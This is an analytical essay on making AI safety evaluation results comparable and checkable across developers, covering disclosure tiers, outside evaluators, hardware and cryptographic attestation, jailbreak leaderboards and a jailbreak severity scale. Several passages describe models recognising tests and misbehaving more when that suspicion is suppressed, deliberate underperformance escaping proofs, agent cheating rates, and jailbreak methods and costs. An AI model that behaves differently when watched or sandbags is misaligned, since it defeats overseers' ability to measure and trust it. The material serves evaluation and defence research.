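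Dividing by bytes does not help if the texts are different. Developers could agree on a public text, but a model might have seen it in training, and a developer that wanted a low number could train on it deliberately. Under a limit, a developer would instead want a high number. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued that a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known text would be trivial, but thought perplexity was harder to game than most alternatives. An outside body could avoid both problems by keeping a text secret and running every model on it, but it would need access to unreleased models.

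The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, argues that each company's own trend is the most useful thing to know at first, so companies can publish results before they share a common scale. That seems right as long as the method stays fixed, but the post mentions a concern that OpenAI's series may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A record of a loss figure should therefore include the tokenizer, the size and kind of the text, and an identifier for the exact sample. If two records have different sample identifiers, they would be comparable only as trends.

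### When developers test each other's models

Another way to remove differences in method is for one team to run the same test on both companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025 and published separate accounts that August, both titled *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. OpenAI ran its internal tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic ran its own on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its models' outer safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests.

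Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed the developer's instructions well when those instructions conflicted with a user's request, but were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini.

Results can be hard to compare even when they come from the same test, as the findings on hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) show. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often and made more false statements, in a setting where they could not look anything up.

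As with OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, it matters how refusals are counted, and here the choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose model A declines 70 of 100 questions, answers 12 correctly and gets 18 wrong, while model B declines 10, answers 50 correctly and gets 40 wrong. Model A made false statements on 18% of all questions and model B on 40%. But among the questions they answered, model A was wrong 60% of the time and model B 44%.

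The companies did not present their findings as exact comparisons. Each knew its own models much better than its rival's, including which prompts and settings suited them. A test can therefore elicit one model's behavior more fully than another's, even when the questions and grader are the same. The exercise did show that competitors can compare models without sharing their test software, since each tester needed only access to the other company's models. However, it produced two sets of results with no common scale for combining them.

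### Joint tests by governments

Government institutes have run joint tests mainly to find out where testing methods give different results. Their network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that covered academic knowledge, answers that stray from a supplied document, and performance in several languages.

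A larger exercise, led by Singapore, examined whether safeguards work in languages other than English. The network's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes tests of two open models in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The participants used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on five subjects: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and an AI grader assessed the answers.

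The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm, but so did the AI grader's reliability when checked against human graders. An apparent weakness in one language could therefore come from the model or from the grader. The network also found that human graders needed clearer instructions and that translations needed to fit the local culture. A literal translation can make a dangerous request sound merely odd, and a model that doesn't understand it may give a harmless answer that looks like a successful safeguard.

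The network then tested agents, with Singapore leading the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain leading those on cybersecurity. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the participants say they were more interested in methodological problems than in the models' scores, because testing agents was so new.

These exercises suggest that the common record should also give the language of the prompts and explain how the tester translated them. It should report the grader's error rates for each language as well as each model, since a grader that is accurate in English may be much less so in Telugu. Joint tests could also supply the common reference points that separate tests lack. If several institutes ran the same public model on the same questions, a large gap between their scores would point to a difference in their methods.

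### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92.

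A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it. Anthropic looked for this effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. In about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated safety tests, the model said that it might be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity they associated with that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Pachocki expects models to become still more aware of testing as they get better at predicting text.

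Models' ability to recognise tests can distort comparisons between developers as well as individual scores. If one developer uses obviously artificial scenarios and another copies real customer sessions, the first may report less misbehaviour because its model recognised the test and behaved more carefully. Readers could then mistake a difference in test realism for a difference in safety.

A record could include several facts that bear on this:

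- whether the tester looked for signs of recognition, with "not checked" as a separate value from "none found"
- the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test, and who or what read the transcripts
- whether the tester could read the model's reasoning or only its final answers
- the rate of misbehaviour in runs with and without such a mention
- any change in behaviour when the tester made the scenario more realistic or suppressed the model's suspicion

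Separate rates for runs with and without a mention of a test can matter. Suppose a model misbehaved in 20 of 1,000 runs, a rate of 2%. If it mentioned a test in 400 runs and behaved well in all of them, its rate in the other 600 was 3.3%. The higher figure may be a better guide to ordinary use. This isn't certain, because the runs without a mention may also have involved different tasks.

A low share of mentions is weaker evidence than a high one, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Publishing the share could make this worse, because a developer might train its model to stop mentioning tests so that its record looks better. The share would then fall even if the model recognised tests as often as before. The record should therefore also state whether the developer trained the model on transcripts of this kind or rewarded it for leaving out such remarks.

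## Keeping tools private while letting outsiders check the claims

A computer can tell whether a message reached it intact. The sender's software calculates a number called a checksum from each piece of the message, and the receiver's software repeats the calculation. If the two numbers differ, the receiver discards the piece and the sender resends it. Both sides want the message to arrive undamaged, so neither has a reason to fake the checksum.

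A reader who is told only that a model is below the danger threshold has no data to recalculate the result from. The developer also benefits if readers believe the claim, because it can release the model sooner and with fewer safeguards. Outsiders therefore need a way to check a common record, and developers need to know which details they can withhold without making that check impossible.

### What developers may hold back

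The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop the most capable AI models. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the details of a biological safety test among three audiences.

| Tier | Audience | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, general method, participants' expertise, models tested*, example tasks*, method of analysis*, main findings*, limitations, full results on public benchmarks |
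| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full threat models*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation*, how testers enhanced the model* |
| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses in the model*, training data, private datasets |

An asterisk marks details whose tier depends on the result. For example, a developer would normally name the model it tested, but not if the test found a weakness attackers could exploit. It could tell more people about the weakness after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

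"Model enhancements" is the Forum's term for elicitation. Many of the experts it consulted wanted developers to publish details of their elicitation, but too few agreed for the Forum to put those details in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent on elicitation, or general facts such as whether the model had tools.

Some experts also want more openness in every category when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need to review such a claim, and the details are less likely to help an attacker if the ability is absent. If the model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that a developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Reports on dangerous models would then be shorter than reports on weak ones, so a short report would be a hint that the model is dangerous.

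The Forum's rule is to share a detail more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so is harmless. ISED takes the opposite default, advising evaluators to publish as much as they can and to decide deliberately what to withhold. Evaluators would mainly withhold dangerous datasets, methods of attack, and questions that later models might learn in training. In place of a dangerous dataset, an evaluator can explain how it wrote and validated the questions and publish harmless invented examples. ISED argues that hiding a few questions does little to prevent contamination, because a developer could use the published ones to generate similar training material.

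The default matters most for fields that nobody has assessed, which would start out private under the Forum's rule and public under ISED's. A common layer could set in advance who can see each field. A developer that entered "withheld" would also have to state who, if anyone, had seen the missing detail.

### What each field would give away

The fields of a common record differ greatly in how much they reveal. The last column below mostly follows the Forum's tiers.

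| Field | What it reveals about private tools | How it could help a misuser | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Little | Can identify a weak version | Public, unless it has an unfixed weakness |
| Safeguards on or off | Little | Little, if the entry omits how they work | Public |
| Counts of correct, wrong and refused answers | Little | Gives a rough idea of the model's ability | Public |
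| Attempts and time limits | The testing budget | Little | Public |
| Tools and scaffold | How the developer builds agents | Points to a more capable setup | Names public, code and prompts for trusted reviewers |
| Extra training | Methods that rivals would value | Could serve as a recipe for drawing out dangerous abilities | Hours public, method for trusted reviewers |
| Rule for counting a success | Part of the test's design | Usually little | Public |
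| Grader's full instructions | Most of the test's design | May contain the correct steps of a dangerous procedure | Trusted reviewers |
| Questions and answers | The whole test | May contain dangerous knowledge | Evaluators and governments, with one redacted example public |
| Successful jailbreak prompts | How the safeguards work | Lets anyone repeat the attack | Developer and government until there is a fix |

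Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers, could publish most of what was missing from their records without losing much. This includes refusals, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. The exception is extra training, which can change a score a great deal but is also one of the most sensitive details.

A question's fingerprint can reveal the reference answer, because the answer is used to calculate it. If the method is public, someone who has a multiple-choice question but not its answer can try each option and see which one produces the published fingerprint. Testers could prevent this by including a secret key in the calculation and sharing the key only among themselves.

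Publishing results for each question creates a different problem. Readers can use them to convert a one-attempt score into a ten-attempt score, but a developer could also use them to find the questions its model gets wrong and train on similar ones. A tester can avoid this by publishing only how many questions the model solved a given number of times. Suppose a model attempted each of 200 questions ten times, and it failed 100 every time, solved 60 twice and solved 40 all ten times. A reader can calculate from these figures alone that the model's score is 26% for one attempt, 36% for three and 50% for ten, without learning which questions the model got wrong.

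### Outside evaluators and the AEF-1 standard

Even with these fields filled in, readers are relying on the developer's word. One solution is to show the private material to an outsider who reports on it. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), outside assessors can confirm a developer's results, apply their own methods and supply expertise the developer lacks.

AEF-1 is a set of minimum conditions for such work. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the nonprofit founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the network of evaluators that issued the standard in December 2025. SecureBio helped to write it and explains in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* how it meets the conditions:

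- It tests versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and asks for versions without safety filters or safety training.
- It refuses any funding that depends on the results, and discloses whether it received funding for the work.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing of its reports.
- It publishes the settings, the scaffolds, the versions it tested and the length of its access.
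- It lets developers ask for the removal of confidential business information, but not of unfavourable findings, and states whether any removal affects its conclusions.

SecureBio also goes beyond the standard by keeping a holdout set of questions that it shows to no one outside the organization and uses to check whether its other questions have leaked. Developers receive only summary statistics, so they cannot train for particular tasks.

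AEF-1 sets conditions for the evaluator's access and freedom but doesn't cover the quality of the test. An evaluator could meet every condition and still choose questions that miss the main danger. Evaluations that meet the conditions can also differ greatly in how much they check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that can withstand deception. If a record included the level, readers could tell a three-week test from a year of inspection.

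### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's, so they can watch training and question staff as well as test a finished model. In September 2026 more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

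1. Evaluators are independent of the developer and keep editorial control, and no payment depends on their findings.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence and can speak directly to the company's board. The redaction process has a time limit and may only protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
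4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do similar work.

The signatories regard embedded evaluation as an addition to public transparency, not a replacement for it.

Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as information about computing power, is commercially sensitive. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz's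 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Deep access has already allowed METR to dispute Anthropic's claims. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR (2026) was harsher in May about the company's February report, which it thought did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised an internal survey on the use of models for its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. METR also noted that Anthropic's argument relied heavily on private test suites and internal monitoring.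 Readers with only the public document could not have checked that evidence.

Readers may still see little of the evidence after an outside review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions, and its agreement allowed it to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That is much better than silent editing and gives readers a reason to trust METR's conclusions, but they cannot compare the redacted evidence with evidence from another company.

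By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with few redactions that mattered. METR found that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A common record could include a similar statement for each redaction, which would put very little burden on developers.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, questions whether there is much to audit yet. She argues that companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody can develop safety standards from private judgements alone. Her objection is a good argument for a common record, because an evaluator can check "118 of 200 correct, one attempt, safeguards on" far more easily than "low risk". Someone would still have to decide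 how many correct answers should count as dangerous.

### Are the evaluators independent enough?

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has large gaps in its rules on conflicts of interest. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. One member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the October assessment, yet the correct answer on the checklist was "No". METR disclosed the talks itself. Scientific journals usually have broader rules. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

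Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. His example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over it. The concern is that an evaluator might be too harsh on its investor's rival. American heart associations handle a similar conflict by letting an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

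Critics also worry about evaluators' social and professional ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for accountants. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics attack evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and has long been interested in AI risk.

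METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic on a threshold and on the quality of the company's argument, even though it depends on Anthropic for access. This shows that METR can criticise the company, but wanting to be invited back could still influence what it investigates or how strongly it words a finding. Stricter independence rules would shrink the pool of evaluators, since many people who understand frontier models well have worked at the companies that build them.

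Some of the gaps are easy to close. Evaluators could use the common record to disclose any jobs, consulting, investments and discussions about future jobs with the developer or its competitors over the past four years. Disclosure does not help much when an evaluator depends on the developer for future access and funding, because the evaluator still needs both after disclosing it.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The signatories of the September letter would exclude evaluators that have other significant business with the developer, a condition that large consulting firms may struggle to meet. The Federation of American Scientists'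 *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a separate body accredit and fund evaluators, which would weaken the tie between companies and those who evaluate them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

### Whether developers act on the findings

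When an outside evaluator finds that a model is unsafe, no set procedure follows like the one for a damaged Internet packet, where the software at the two ends arranges a new copy. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, looks at how often companies publicly respond.

Researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings that might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case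 led to binding action.

The 86% can include warnings that companies acted on, because a response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company publicly linked to the finding. A company that quietly fixed the problem would appear not to have responded. The public knows about OpenAI's fix for the DNA-screening weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, because SecureBio wrote about it.

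A common layer could make it easier to trace how developers respond to safety findings. A developer could file a reply under the same identifier as the original finding, with the date and the change it made, and the evaluator could then add the result of a second test. If the developer didn't reply, everyone could see that. The layer would not force a company to fix anything, but researchers could find out whether the company had without searching hundreds of reports.

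### Tests that need no help from the developer

Outsiders can also test the models that companies sell to the public, which requires no access to private tools. Because they apply one method to every model, they avoid many of the differences that make developers' own results hard to compare.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, did this for safeguards in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the nonprofit broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built software to recombine them automatically. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models, looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It then estimated how much an attacker using the same software would spend to find one.

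Finding an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every subject cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the $58 for Grok 4.5.

These prices depend on FAR.AI's software and assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit based on failed attempts, and a new kind of attack could cost much less. FAR.AI describes its results as a floor and does not certify any model as secure.

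Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers more models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has published 78 model reports based on 17 benchmarks, and it keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. These are three of its results from November 2026, where lower is better:

| Model | Chemical weapons jailbreaks | Biological weapons jailbreaks | Cheating by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
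| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Each jailbreak figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards and about a 95% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a company may close the account, but most readers who saw only the single-attempt figures would underestimate the risk.

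Gray Swan also runs public contests to find new attacks. In the second half of November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models, and about 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 of the participants broke a model, so the average covers a wide range of skill.

FAR.AI reports results in dollars and Gray Swan reports them in percentages, and the two cannot be converted into each other. A common record could still list both beside the developer's own results, with the version and date of each test.

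Outside tests of this kind show how well a product resists the attacks testers tried. They cannot determine whether the underlying model has a dangerous ability, because testers without special access cannot use a version with the safeguards switched off. The tests also take place after release, when attackers can already use the model.

### Attestation with trusted hardware

Attestation is technical proof that a stated program ran on a stated model, given without revealing either. A developer could use it to prove a result to people who have never seen its model, without relying on an evaluator's word.

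It could protect evaluators too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both companies and evaluators have secrets, and that current arrangements protect evaluators especially poorly. An evaluator that sends its questions to a company's servers trusts the company not to save them.

In Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, both parties put their secrets into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. The steps are:

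1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test software and questions.
2. The sealed environment starts up and produces a signed description of the software it has loaded, along with an encryption key. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signature.
3. The developer and the auditor check the description. The developer then sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends its encrypted software and questions.
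4. The environment runs the test and releases only a single overall result.
5. It signs a statement that links the result to fingerprints of the model, the software and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.
6. A customer who later uses the model in the same kind of environment can receive proof that it is the one in the log.

Step 6 would also let outsiders distinguish versions that share a name, such as the versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested. Any change to a model's weights changes its fingerprint, so a company could not test one version and then claim that a different one was tested.

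Schnabl and colleagues built a working version on Amazon's cloud and tested the small model Llama 3.1 8B, which they had to compress to fit. The test cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without the sealed environment and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU). The sealed version was therefore about 48 times as expensive as normal use on a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the cost ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU, which leaves out the extra cost of sealing. The sealed version was also about 110 times slower than the GPU, and the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model.

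Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about five times. A safety test usually costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to develop a frontier model, so a developer could afford that overhead. Model size is a harder limit, because frontier models need many GPUs and the protected GPUs available in 2025 could not work together.

Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in this case. Running the same test on hardware from several makers would let readers choose which maker to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then expose the model or the questions.

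### Attestation with cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. It needs no trusted chip, only mathematics and some assumptions about which problems are hard to solve. *NanoZK* (2026) describes how a developer and an auditor would use one:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
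2. The auditor sends a question.
3. The developer runs the model and returns the answer with a proof.
4. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment and rejects the answer if they do not match.

In this arrangement the developer sees the questions, unlike in a sealed environment. An auditor with a private test could therefore use each question only once.

Proofs also take a long time to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives measurements for an earlier system, zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. At that rate, a test of 200 questions would take about 22 hours to prove with one run per question, or nine days with ten. The paper's alternative produces proofs in milliseconds, but it replaces zkLLM's cryptographic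 guarantees with an assumption about how easily different models' internal calculations can be told apart.

Perplexity may be the easiest measure to prove, because it needs no grader and no written answers. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first commits to its model's weights. The auditor then supplies texts, and the developer proves the committed model's score on them under its training objective. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer cannot train that model on the texts after seeing them. This would partly address the worry that developers could game a perplexity limit, although the auditor would need fresh texts for every new model. Producing the proof for 512 tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds, counting only the operations that were measured.

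*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove that a company's commercial service is running the model it advertises. Earlier systems prove the calculations of a simplified, whole-number version of the model, while Song's method works with the calculations the service actually performs. To save time, the developer proves only some of these, chosen at random. If half of a response's calculations were wrong, each one chosen would have a one-in-two chance of revealing the fault, so 20 would miss it about once in a million times. The real system checks more than 20 because a dishonest company could keep trying until the random selection missed the fault. Even with sampling, a proof for a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

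Sampling tolerates some skipped calculations. At Song's default setting, a company could skip just under half of them and still pass every time. Lowering the limit to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song chose the default to catch common forms of cheating, such as substituting a cheaper model for a whole response. He acknowledges that the system does not detect a model that deliberately shortens its own reasoning. A model that underperformed on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge would therefore get a valid proof of its low score.

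### A proven result from an inadequate test

If Alder ran its virology test in a sealed environment, the signed statement would establish that the build of 3 May got 118 of the 200 questions (59%) right, according to the stated software. But the test would still leave the model's safeguards on, allow only one attempt at each question and include no extra training. Attestation would make the score more convincing, but the score would be no better as an estimate of what an attacker could get from the model.

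A secret grader would also remain a problem. The log would contain a fingerprint of the grading software, so readers could confirm that Alder used the same grader for two models. But they would not know what the grader scores as a success, and a claim that relies on the grader would still fail Clark's test for open interoperation.

Developers could also choose which results to publish. Alder might test several slightly different models and release the one with the lowest score. Each would have a different fingerprint, so nobody reading the log could tell that the models were nearly identical. A rule requiring Alder to say before the test which model it plans to release would prevent this.

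Combining attestation with outside review may be the most useful arrangement. An outside evaluator could inspect the questions, the grader and the limits on time and tools, then publish its opinion with the fingerprint of the software it approved. Trusted hardware would prove that later tests used that software, so the evaluator would not have to supervise each one. The evaluator would still need to review the elicitation for every new model, because prompts and training that bring out one model's full ability may not work on the next.

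## Rating safeguard failures on a shared severity scale

Readers can usually wait for an outside review of a test result, but when a new jailbreak is found, the developer, and sometimes a government, may have to decide within hours whether to fix the safeguards, restrict the model or leave it alone. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and several competitors began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is that covers only hacking. Companies would share only a few severity levels and the criteria for assigning them, which is much less than a full result record, so the scale is a good early trial of how much rivals can agree on.

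### The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. By Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, was calling US officials about a report that described its researchers getting past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon had reportedly told Anthropic first.

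Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) writes that the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model.

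Anthropic accepted that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The dispute was over how serious this was. Sources told Axios that the jailbreak gave access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security, and one source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". Anthropic replied that the method was simple and worked on other models. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She thought that the government had overreacted and that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders of a system normally ask.

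Anthropic later tested eight other models, and all of them, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Many less capable models could also find the same vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers little they did not already have, although Anthropic ran the tests and had the most to gain from that conclusion. It is weaker evidence about what else the same method might have enabled.

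The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to CyberScoop, the return resulted from an agreement with the Commerce Department. The two sides had agreed on a fix but not on how serious the problem had been. Anthropic wrote that developers had no common standard for deciding which jailbreaks to treat as urgent, and that governments had none for deciding when to act.

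### How much a jailbreak unlocks

Part of the difficulty is that Fable 5's safeguards deliberately block some harmless work. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding a vulnerability that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
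| Benign | Debugging | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

A minor jailbreak reaches only into the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of them. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor.

That is debatable for Amazon's report, because the model wrote exploit code in one case and Anthropic's own list puts exploit development in the high-risk category. Anthropic's defence depends less on the category than on the finding that other models could write the same code. The draft scale measures how much an attacker gains, which can be nothing even when a safeguard fails to block something it should have blocked.

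"Universal" also needs a definition, since another tester might not use FAR.AI's cut-off of three quarters of harmful requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the companies drafting the scale want a standard definition.

### Four axes and five levels

Anthropic published a fuller draft soon after Fable 5's return. A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes:

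| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The model does expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the method works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or tasks |
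| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known method into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at prompting language models. Poor output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists fifty possible vulnerabilities and only an expert can tell which three are real, the attacker still has to supply that expertise.

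The rating then takes four steps:

1. Score capability gain, from 0 to 4. If the score is zero, stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, or "Informational".
2. Otherwise, score the other three axes.
3. Add the four scores and convert the total into a provisional level: CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical).
4. Decide whether the formula understates the danger. The rater may raise the provisional level but may not lower it.

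The draft gives several reasons for raising a jailbreak's severity level. A narrow, unreliable method might still produce one devastating result, such as a new critical flaw in software that millions of people use. The developer may have no quick fix, or the jailbreak may become much more dangerous when combined with another that has not been fixed.

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, and Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic in spirit. This is a reason to add the scores, since adding points on a logarithmic scale corresponds to multiplying the quantities they represent. A jailbreak that gives an attacker three times as much help per target as another, and works on four times as many targets, could do roughly twelve times as much harm.

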